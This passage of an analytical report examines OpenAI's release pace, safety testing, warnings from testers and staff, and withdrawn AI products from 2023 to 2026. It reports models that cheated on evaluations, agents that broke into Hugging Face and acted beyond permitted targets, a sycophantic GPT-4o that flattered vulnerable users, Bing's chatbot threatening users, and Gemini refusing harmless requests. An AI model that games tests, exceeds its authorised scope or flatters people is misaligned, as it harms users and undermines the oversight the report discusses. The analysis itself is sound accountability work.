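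To fix this, METR needed longer or harder tasks that the model couldn't cheat on, and those take time to design. Running the same tasks for a few more days would have done little. When a company releases a much more capable model every couple of months, outside tests can go out of date faster than anyone replaces them.

OpenAI also had the legal right to block METR from publishing conclusions that drew on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review had changed none of its conclusions. It praised the arrangement as a step forward but warned the public not to treat it as formal oversight.

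### More testing in less time

OpenAI's best answer to complaints about short testing is that calendar days are a poor measure of effort. *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes OpenAI's "most extensive evaluation period yet". It was almost certainly not the longest, since a period longer than GPT-4's would have begun around New Year, before OpenAI had released even GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI did put a great deal of work into the tests, including automated attacks that looked for ways around its safeguards. These attacks used about 700,000 A100-equivalent hours of computing, which 10,000 A100 chips could complete in about three days.

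Computers can try millions of attacks at once, so a company can finish this kind of test sooner by spending more money. OpenAI also built a way to estimate some of what it would otherwise have to learn from users. It took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and used software to count how many of the new replies broke its rules. From these counts, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.5, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

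This is better than guessing, and it lets OpenAI find some problems without exposing anyone to them. But the simulation replaces only the last reply, so everything before that comes from a conversation with the older model. It can't show how a person's conversations with the new model would develop over three months of talking every night.

OpenAI had published similar forecasts for GPT-5.5, but by the release of GPT-5.6 it had changed its method too much to compare those forecasts fairly with what happened. It said it would prioritize such comparisons in future system cards. OpenAI had improved the method before finding out how well the earlier version worked, which is an easy mistake to make when launches are only eleven weeks apart.

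OpenAI also says it starts with strict safeguards and relaxes them as it learns. GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but they also refused some legitimate work. If the safeguards are too strict, users will complain within hours and nobody will have been hurt. Short intervals between releases suit this kind of learning better than any other.

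### Short intervals and small steps

Gradualism seems to support frequent releases. People adjust more easily to small changes, and when something goes wrong after a small change, engineers have fewer possible causes to check. By this argument, the strategy requires the frequent launches that OpenAI's critics cite.

The safety argument for iterative deployment depends on steps being small as well as frequent, and some steps in 2026 were not small. GPT-6 Astra arrived 56 days after GPT-5.6. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar puzzles, the score rose from 8% to nearly 100%, though OpenAI ran Astra with somewhat different settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra built working attacks for 39% of a set of software vulnerabilities from the previous three months, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol (11.5% with looser limits). The score on a set of PhD-level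 science questions rose only slightly, from 94.6% to 96%.

A user who asked both models about chemistry might have noticed almost no difference, but a company defending its network faced a new kind of threat. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, which means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. The wait before its release was 56 days, exactly the median interval since GPT-5.1, although one would expect an unusually long wait if larger advances got more testing time.

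OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing once it realised that the model might reach the Critical level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company also required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and restricted internal use at first. But OpenAI had to revise the published results after launch. On 9 September it added cautions about what its alignment tests could establish, and on 22 September it replaced scores from a health test that it had misconfigured. It is good that OpenAI made the corrections openly, but readers who relied on the first version to decide whether to use Astra for health questions had wrong scores for 19 days.

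### How long a lesson takes

For a release to make the next model safer, somebody has to notice a fault, find its cause, change the training and check that the change worked. If all that takes *L* days, and the company releases a model every *g* days, then about *L*/*g* more models come out before any of them can benefit. At OpenAI's recent average of 58 days between releases, the next model can benefit if the process takes a month, but about three more models will come out first if it takes six.

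Some faults appear almost immediately. In 2025, OpenAI began rolling back an overly flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it. Attacks that get around safeguards also tend to surface quickly, because people post them online.

After one of its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took less than two months to build an evaluation that tests whether a model facing a very hard or impossible hacking task will attack things outside its permitted targets. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is the kind of improvement the doctrine promises, but GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled in September, was again taking actions beyond its assignment without permission. OpenAI may have taught Astra to pass this kind of test without teaching its models to stay within bounds in general.

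A more trivial fault took longer to understand. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. The company noticed this while testing GPT-5.5 for coding, and by the end of April 2026 it had traced the cause to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. The training had rewarded answers that mentioned such creatures, and the tendency had spread to the model's other personalities. OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. For GPT-5.5, it added an instruction not to mention goblins unless the user's request called for them.

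OpenAI released four more major models in the 169 days between the release of GPT-5.1 and the explanation. Talk of goblins is harmless, and OpenAI would surely have looked harder for the source of something dangerous. But a harmful habit can also be subtle, and if nobody is looking for it, it can spread through several generations of models in the same way. The instruction was a quick repair that could stop the current model from talking about goblins in a day, but it would have done nothing for the next model if OpenAI hadn't also learned which reward caused the habit.

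A model's effects on people take the longest to learn about. Families suing OpenAI over harm to users describe conversations that went on for months. Frequent small changes make sudden faults easier to trace, but they make this kind of gradual harm harder to trace. Someone who became dependent on ChatGPT between November 2025 and May 2026 could have talked to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and even a careful researcher would struggle to say which of them caused the harm. By the time a study of GPT-5.1's users was ready, GPT-5.1 would no longer be the model most people used.

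OpenAI can still learn about slow harms by studying what all its chatbots have in common, such as always being available and always answering, because those findings will apply to later models. It can also keep an older version running for a comparison group. But a company that launches a model every two months and judges each one by its first few weeks will mainly get better at catching faults that appear that early.

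### Launches timed to rivals

If safety alone set OpenAI's dates, its rivals' launches wouldn't matter, but OpenAI's launches do seem to bunch around theirs. In the year covered by the comparison with Anthropic and Google, four of OpenAI's six major releases came within a week of one of theirs:

- GPT-4.5 came three days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- GPT-5 came two days after Claude Opus 4.1.
- GPT-5.1 came six days before Gemini 3 Pro.
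- GPT-5.3-Codex came on the same day as Claude Opus 4.6.

About 28% of the days in that year fell within a week of a major release by either rival. If OpenAI had picked its dates at random, fewer than two of the six would land that close on average, and four or more would do so about 6% of the time. This is suggestive, but the sample is tiny, and a different choice of period or of which models count as major could change the result.

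Even a clear pattern in release dates wouldn't show who was following whom. Anthropic may have hurried Opus 4.1 out ahead of GPT-5, and GPT-5.1 came out before Gemini 3 Pro, so it can't have been a response to that model's reception. Rivals also buy the same new chips and like to announce models before the same holidays, which could bring their releases close together. A company that has finished testing a model can hold it for a week, or announce it a week early, without skipping any tests.

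The "code red" of December 2025 is better evidence because it gives some indication of cause. After Gemini 3 Pro came out to great acclaim on 18 November, OpenAI's leaders sent staff a "code red" memo calling for more work on ChatGPT. News outlets reported that OpenAI then brought the release of GPT-5.2 forward from late December to 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told Wired that the company had been working on the model for months, though she accepted that the code red and the extra resources had helped.

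Both accounts can be true. A company can work on a model for months and still rush the last two weeks, and extra staff can finish the same tests sooner. If the reports are right, OpenAI changed a launch date because of a rival's success, which fits the commercial explanation better than the safety one. To show that the change also made the launch less safe, a critic would have to know what OpenAI had planned to do in the days it gave up. If it had planned to spend them polishing the product, the change had little effect on safety.

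GPT-4o reflects worse on OpenAI, if the reports about it are accurate. The company launched it the day before Google's annual developer conference, planned the launch party before the tests, and gave testers about a week. OpenAI appears to have set the date first and made the testing fit it.

Competition was at least as fierce when OpenAI held Astra back for more tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the Financial Times described Astra's launch as an attempt to retake the technical lead from Anthropic before a planned share listing. OpenAI therefore had strong reasons to hurry both times, but it sped up in December 2025 and slowed down in the summer of 2026. One difference is that Astra had come close to a threshold in the Preparedness Framework that requires extra safeguards, even for use inside the company. Two cases can't prove a rule, but these are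 consistent with OpenAI letting competition influence its release dates until a model nears a limit the company set in advance.

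## Warnings from testers, staff and users

Most warnings about a chatbot fall outside OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so somebody has to judge each one on its merits, often days before a launch. A company may miss a warning, consider one but launch anyway, or make its staff afraid to give one. A missed warning usually means the company was looking in the wrong place, which can happen even to a developer that is sincere about safety. Overruled and discouraged warnings are better evidence about a company's sincerity, because somebody in charge knew about the problem or preferred not to know.

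### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them to win their approval. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, collects examples that users reported. One person told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and could hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

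The fullest account of the cause is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

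Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose a user shares a bad business plan. Honest criticism scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on users' approval, while flattery scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for a tenth of the total, criticism scores higher overall, by 0.75 to 0.54, but if it counts for half, flattery does, by 0.70 to 0.55. Once approval counts for more than a third, the model starts learning to flatter, even if the main signal stays the same.

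OpenAI checked the update in four ways before launch. It ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, and safety tests that mostly looked for harm by malicious users. Experts also talked to the model to see how it felt to use, which the company calls a "vibe check". In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their behaviour with everyone else's. The automated tests looked good and the users liked the model, but some experts said it "felt" slightly off. None of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

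*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers had made many candidate versions and that one known as HH did best in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH went too far in praising people and keeping conversations going.

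The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which the reporters say happened before the launch decision. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. But if the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a more specific warning than it admitted to.

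OpenAI watched early use for two days after the launch. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April, three days after completing the rollout, it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

### Did the release reveal the fault?

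Critics and defenders of iterative deployment can both cite this episode as evidence. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) compared the account to a good engineering report on a service failure and was delighted by its detail. He also thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the experts.

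OpenAI concluded that tests won't catch everything and that real use helps it spot subtle problems. That is true in general, but this is a weak example because the experts had noticed the problem without any release. The A/B test was also a form of real use, and its results misled OpenAI. Users who complained in public after the full launch exposed the fault.

Users' approval was poor evidence that nothing was wrong, because people like flattery. Suppose, again with invented figures, that OpenAI had thought there was a 10% chance that the update was sycophantic. If a sycophantic model gets good ratings 90% of the time and a sound one gets them 50% of the time, good ratings should have raised that chance to 17%. If experts are three times as likely to say that a model feels off when it is sycophantic, their complaint should have raised it to 38%. OpenAI treated the good ratings as a reason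 to set aside the experts' complaint, even though sycophancy would have explained both.

This fits motivated reasoning fairly well, since OpenAI readily accepted the good news and discounted the bad news as subjective. But it's only one decision, and the staff who made it may simply have trusted numbers more than impressions, as many engineers do. They had less excuse for lacking a test for sycophancy, because researchers had described the risk by 2021 and Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. Sycophancy was also against OpenAI's own rules for how its models should behave.

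The episode doesn't fit well with the view that learning from deployment was merely an excuse, because a company using it that way would have had little reason to tell the public that its testers had noticed the problem and that it had launched anyway.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

The rollback restored a version from late March, known as GG, as the default for hundreds of millions of people. GG was also too flattering. Altman said at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

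This second decision counts against OpenAI more than the launch does. On 25 April its leaders had good test results and a contrary impression from a few experts. By 29 April they knew that GG had a milder form of a fault they considered a possible danger to people's mental health, and they kept GG because it was better at other things. They may have judged the milder form tolerable while they worked on a repair, but they were no longer relying on misleading test results.

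OpenAI also promised to change how it reviews updates. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat problems such as deception and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, and publish the known limitations of even small updates. It committed to blocking a launch based on testers' impressions even when the A/B test looked good.

OpenAI kept its promise about sycophancy tests. The GPT-5 system card, released in August 2025, included sycophancy scores, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that the new model was less sycophantic. The best evidence on whether OpenAI would block a launch is that in September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour. But that was not the harder case, in which users love an update and a few experts dislike it. Outsiders would probably never hear about such a case, because OpenAI would quietly drop an update they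 weren't expecting.

Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its repairs and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. Some promises were too vague to check. For example, OpenAI planned an extra trial phase for volunteers "in some cases", so skipping it for a particular release would not break the promise.

OpenAI seems to have retained the more general lesson about reward signals less well. It had learned to test for sycophancy but still couldn't predict what a new reward would do, and a few months later another reward unexpectedly started the models talking about goblins.

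### Emotional reliance, from 2020 to 2025

The sycophancy update lasted only days, but OpenAI's staff had worried about a related harm for five years. In 2020 the app Replika used OpenAI's technology to let people create chatbot friends, and many users fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

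Staff argued over whether to allow such apps. Krueger thought Replika was risky, while others said adults should be free to do what they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later told the Times that some of the harm to ChatGPT's users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

OpenAI acted on this early warning and gave up Replika as a customer. But it was one app among many, and OpenAI had much more at stake when the same worry arose about its own chatbot.

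In 2024 OpenAI prepared a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT, and outside testers with early access told it "I'll miss you" when they finished. That led OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab to run two studies. In one, they analysed more than 4 million conversations from 4,076 people and surveyed them about how the chatbot made them feel. In the other, they recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. The voice made little difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

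Lonely people may use a chatbot more, so the studies don't prove that heavy use caused the harm. They were still a warning, and in March 2025 Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* said it applied to any company that optimises a chatbot for engagement. A month later, OpenAI chose HH partly because people were more likely to come back to it every day, even though its own researchers had just linked heavy use to worse outcomes.

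That March, Altman and other leaders also began to receive strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. Altman passed the emails to his staff and asked them to investigate. OpenAI didn't know how common such conversations were, because its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not for distress. This was mostly a missed warning, though OpenAI chose what to search for and by then had five years of reasons to include distress.

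The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died.

### The lawsuits

One of those who died was Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They later added an allegation that OpenAI had weakened its rules for conversations about suicide in order to keep people using the product.

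OpenAI denies causing his death, and said in its court response that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. But after the family sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By November 2025 it faced five lawsuits over deaths.

The allegation about weakened rules matters most. If a court found that OpenAI had relaxed a safeguard to increase use, knowing the risk, that would show the company put money ahead of its own safety rules. If the safeguards failed because nobody had tested them over hundreds of messages, the company may still have been negligent, but the failure would be weaker evidence of insincerity. Lawsuits can require companies to hand over internal messages, so these cases may eventually provide evidence that outsiders rarely get.

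### The figures of October 2025, and the pressure to grow

In October 2025 OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates how many users showed signs of distress. The paper also describes how OpenAI retrained GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians, and compares the retrained model with the August version on a new set of difficult conversations.

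| Subject | Share of weekly users | Acceptable answers, August GPT-5 | Acceptable answers, October GPT-5 | Fall in bad answers since GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 0.07% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so Platformer calculated that 0.07% meant 560,000 people and 0.15% meant 1.2 million. The groups overlap, and these people might have been in distress even without ChatGPT. OpenAI also warned that a search for something so rare will flag many people who are well. If its software wrongly flagged 4 in every 10,000 users, more than half of the 0.07% would be false alarms.

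The improvement is real but probably smaller than the middle columns suggest. OpenAI wrote the tests and trained the model towards the same definitions of a good answer, so a large rise in scores was likely. The clinicians' ratings are a better guide, although they compare the new model with the older GPT-4o. Pairs of clinicians also agreed on an answer only 71–77% of the time. Outside experts also saw progress. Nina Vasan, whose laboratory at Stanford tested GPT-5 that October, praised its advice but said it couldn't detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

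OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models. Iterative deployment is supposed to lead to changes like this. But OpenAI had known since at least March that heavy users fared worse, and it released GPT-5 in August without that standard test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* scores the August model at only 0.507 for emotional reliance, so the new default model for hundreds of millions of people failed about half of these cases, though the cases were hard.

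In the same months, OpenAI made ChatGPT suggest breaks during long sessions, sent sensitive conversations to safer models, began searching chats for talk of self-harm, and offered alerts to parents. During 2026 it started estimating users' ages so it could apply stricter rules to teenagers, and it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Its forecasts of GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour that summer also covered replies on mental health.

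Some users disliked the safer GPT-5 and said they had lost a friend. In mid-October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again. He also said adults would be able to have erotic conversations, which would lift the ban from the Replika years. OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect people's well-being, but it announced the plan before it had their answer.

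That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he told staff that OpenAI was under more competitive pressure than ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether people return, because return visits show that ChatGPT is useful.

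A growth target is normal for a business, but daily use counts both people who return to ChatGPT because it helps them and people who can't stop using it. OpenAI had accepted a less popular chatbot for the sake of safety, which is some evidence of sincerity, though GPT-5 was also its most capable model and OpenAI would have launched it anyway. Within three months, its leaders were treating the loss of users' affection as an emergency. Whether they compromised safety depends on what they did to win users back, which the memo's goal alone doesn't show.

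### Bing's chatbot in February 2023

Microsoft had a similar experience two years before the sycophancy update. On 7 February 2023 it opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. The chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, threatened some of them in long conversations and told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that it loved him. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

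Gary Marcus soon drew attention to a November 2022 complaint on a Microsoft support forum. A user in India, where Microsoft had been running trials of a Bing chatbot called Sydney, had written that the chatbot was misbehaving and quoted its rude replies. If the complaint was genuine, the behaviour had surfaced more than two months before the launch, when the chatbot had far fewer users.

Microsoft may well have missed a single post on a busy forum. In June 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported a more serious warning. According to its sources, OpenAI had told Microsoft that it was risky to rush the model into Bing without more training, and Microsoft went ahead. OpenAI urged caution even though it also had much to gain from the launch. Microsoft was trying to win searches from Google at the time, so it seems to have considered the warning and overruled it for commercial reasons.

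Microsoft found that long sessions could confuse the model and, about ten days after the Bing launch, sensibly limited conversations to five questions. OpenAI also heard about the problem, and the episode started a discussion among its staff about how models might manipulate people. More than two years later, OpenAI admitted that its own safeguards could fail in long conversations. The model had changed several times by then, and the safeguards failed in a different way, but engineers who had learned from Bing would at least have known to test long conversations.

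### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Warnings can influence a launch only if people are willing to give them. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

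OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

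Korbak gave a different account. He said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. METR's access had increased during the investigation. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* pointed out that OpenAI first planned for two days on its premises, then invited METR back twice because the data had gaps. The visits totaled six days, according to beSpacific's copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

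Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their side in more detail on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the investigation, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow them. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems easy to monitor. He said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work.

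Wang said OpenAI had given her a different reason, which was her access to an executive's email. She said she had been given that access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT hadn't done so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article about a technique behind GPT-6 Astra that might make the model harder to monitor.

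The accounts are more compatible than they sound. If the rules were changing week by week, someone acting in good faith could have broken one, and OpenAI could be right that a violation occurred. OpenAI might also have enforced its rules more strictly against people whose work was inconvenient. Its silence about specifics is weak evidence for either side, since employers often keep such matters private for legal reasons. Better evidence would be the written policies in force that summer and how OpenAI treated people who mishandled information in ways unrelated to safety.

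The evidence is clearer in an earlier case because it was in writing. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and the company released former employees from the promise. Whatever their purpose, the agreements discouraged former staff from giving warnings.

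The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify cutting back METR's access. That had not happened by mid-November, when OpenAI announced it was bringing in METR and Apollo Research. The announcement counts against the suspicion that OpenAI wanted to get rid of outside evaluators. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, made the broader point that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers.

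The dismissals may discourage warnings even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. A researcher who doesn't know which rule the three broke will find it safest to tell evaluators less. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations. Doing so would take the company little effort and would help its staff whichever account is true.

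## Features withdrawn after release

A company that launches a product despite its testers' doubts can still withdraw it once people start getting hurt. But a withdrawal, like a cancellation, may have business or legal causes, and the announcements often sound much the same whatever the reason.

An outsider judging a withdrawal needs to know both why the company removed the feature and how much money it gave up by doing so. Suppose two companies each discover that a voice feature is making some lonely users more isolated. One removes it while a tenth of its subscribers use it every day, knowing that many will cancel. The other waits until hardly anyone uses it, and saves money on computing by removing it. Both can truthfully say that they acted on evidence of harm, but only the first has shown that it would give up revenue to prevent that harm.

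Four companies withdrew or held back these six products between 2024 and 2026.

| Product | Harm, and who raised it | Time until withdrawal | Cost to the company | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini's images of people (Google) | Inaccurate and offensive pictures; users | Three weeks | Six months without the feature | Returned in August 2024 |
| Recall (Microsoft) | Risk to privacy and security; outside critics | 24 days after the announcement, before general release | New laptops lacked their flagship feature | Redesigned; testers got it in November 2024 |
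| Searchable shared chats (OpenAI) | Private conversations in search results; users and journalists | Short, but the launch date is unclear | Almost nothing | OpenAI cleared the chats from Google |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Flattery and emotional dependence; staff, users, doctors and families | 451 days to removal, 641 to retirement | Cancelled subscriptions in 2025, probably little in 2026 | Returned within days for paying users, then retired |
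| Editing photos of real people in Grok (xAI) | Sexualised images of women and children; the public and regulators | A week from the first limits to a block | Some lost use | Other image tools stayed for paying users |
| Sora video app (OpenAI) | Deepfakes and copyright; Hollywood | About six months | Lost a Disney deal but saved about $1 million a day | Closed |

Embarrassment or legal threats best explain what happened to Gemini's images, the shared chats and Grok, while business priorities explain the end of Sora. Recall and GPT-4o are harder to classify.

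### Withdrawals after a public outcry

Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February 2024, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained the fault the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Engineers had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players wouldn't return players of only one ethnicity. They hadn't allowed for requests where a range made no sense, and users got images of Second World War German soldiers who were Black or Asian. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

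Google acted quickly and was fairly candid about its mistake. But it could probably have found the fault before release by spending an afternoon testing a few dozen requests for historical scenes. A company that cared only about its reputation would also have paused the feature, because keeping it available would have brought more ridicule every day.

OpenAI had just as little reason to keep the option that made shared chats searchable. People who shared a ChatGPT conversation through a link could tick a box that let search engines list it, and many ticked it without realising what it meant. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Fast Company had found nearly 4,500 of these conversations on Google. On 31 July 2025 Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, announced that the company was removing the option, which he called a "short-lived experiment". In a statement quoted by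 Willison (2025), he said it gave people "too many opportunities" to share things by accident.

Withdrawing the feature was a good decision, and it cost OpenAI almost no revenue, because hardly anyone subscribes to ChatGPT to appear in search results. A year later, Fortune (2026) found shared conversations with Anthropic's Claude in Google's results, so OpenAI's public mistake had done little to protect Claude's users. Anthropic replied that users control what they share and that it doesn't give search engines a directory of shared chats. OpenAI could have defended its tick box in a similar way, but had decided that a user's formal consent wasn't enough.

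The harm from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was much worse. People used it to alter photographs of women and children so that they appeared nearly naked, and posted the results on X, Musk's social network. On 14 January 2026 X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the company had introduced narrower limits the week before. Regulators increased their pressure on the company in between, and Pakistan Today's *xAI puts limits on Grok image editing after concerns from California, Europe* (2026) linked the block to their concerns. The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that the block wasn't yet working.

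Grok's other image tools on X remained available only to paying subscribers, according to TechSpot. Requiring payment makes abusers easier to identify, but it also sells subscriptions, so xAI's motives are hard to infer from it. The company can't easily claim it had to release the feature to discover the danger. Two years earlier, Raghavan had listed sexually explicit images and depictions of real people among the known problems with image generators, and said Google had tuned Gemini to avoid them.

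### Recall, stopped five days before its preview

Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) describes Recall, software that regularly takes screenshots so that the computer's owner can later search for anything they have seen. Critics worried that an intruder could search the screenshots too. Microsoft stopped Recall before most customers could use it, so this was strictly speaking a delay rather than a withdrawal.

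Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a selling point for a new line of laptops. On 7 June it said that Recall would be off by default, that users would have to prove they were present before searching, and that it had encrypted the search index. Six days later it called off the public preview planned for 18 June and said volunteers in its Windows testing programme would get Recall first.

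The laptops went on sale without their flagship feature, as ABC News' *Microsoft delays controversial AI Recall feature on new Windows computers* reported. Microsoft held Recall back before it had harmed any customers, which fits a sincere safety strategy better than anything Google or xAI did. But a US government review board had severely criticised Microsoft's security that spring, and a scandal over Recall would have been expensive. The company also acted only after outsiders objected to a design that its own staff had approved.

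Microsoft had defended the public preview partly as a chance to learn from how customers used Recall, the usual argument for iterative deployment. It then decided to learn from volunteers first. They received the redesigned version on 22 November, according to Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024), and Microsoft began the general release in April 2025. Microsoft also removed Recall by default from computers managed for work or school, making it optional for employers, according to Petri's *Windows Recall and ‘Click to Do’ Preview Now Available on Copilot+ PCs*.

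### Sora, dropped to save computing power

OpenAI's Sora app let people make and share realistic AI videos, including videos of real people. It reached the top of the iPhone's App Store soon after its launch in September 2025 and quickly drew complaints. In October, OpenAI stopped users from making videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful ones. It also tightened its controls on living people's likenesses after the actor Bryan Cranston and his union complained. Both withdrawals were limited, and the people who requested them had the means to sue.

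On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora altogether. It told CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products with high computing costs, and it didn't present the closure as a safety decision, despite the deepfakes. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026) put Sora's running costs at about $1 million a day, which over a year would be roughly 1% of OpenAI's 2025 spending. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) described unprofitable, energy-intensive products as the obvious ones to cut before a share offering.

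The closing dates also suggest business reasons. OpenAI planned to shut the app on 26 April but to keep selling the video model to developers until 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. If OpenAI had found the videos too dangerous, it would be unlikely to keep selling the model for another five months. Companies that close a product because of its cost normally give customers time to move.

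9to5Google reported that the closure also ended an agreement with Disney that would have let users put Disney characters in their videos. OpenAI gave up something valuable, but for a reason other than safety, so the closure is not evidence of a safety veto.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

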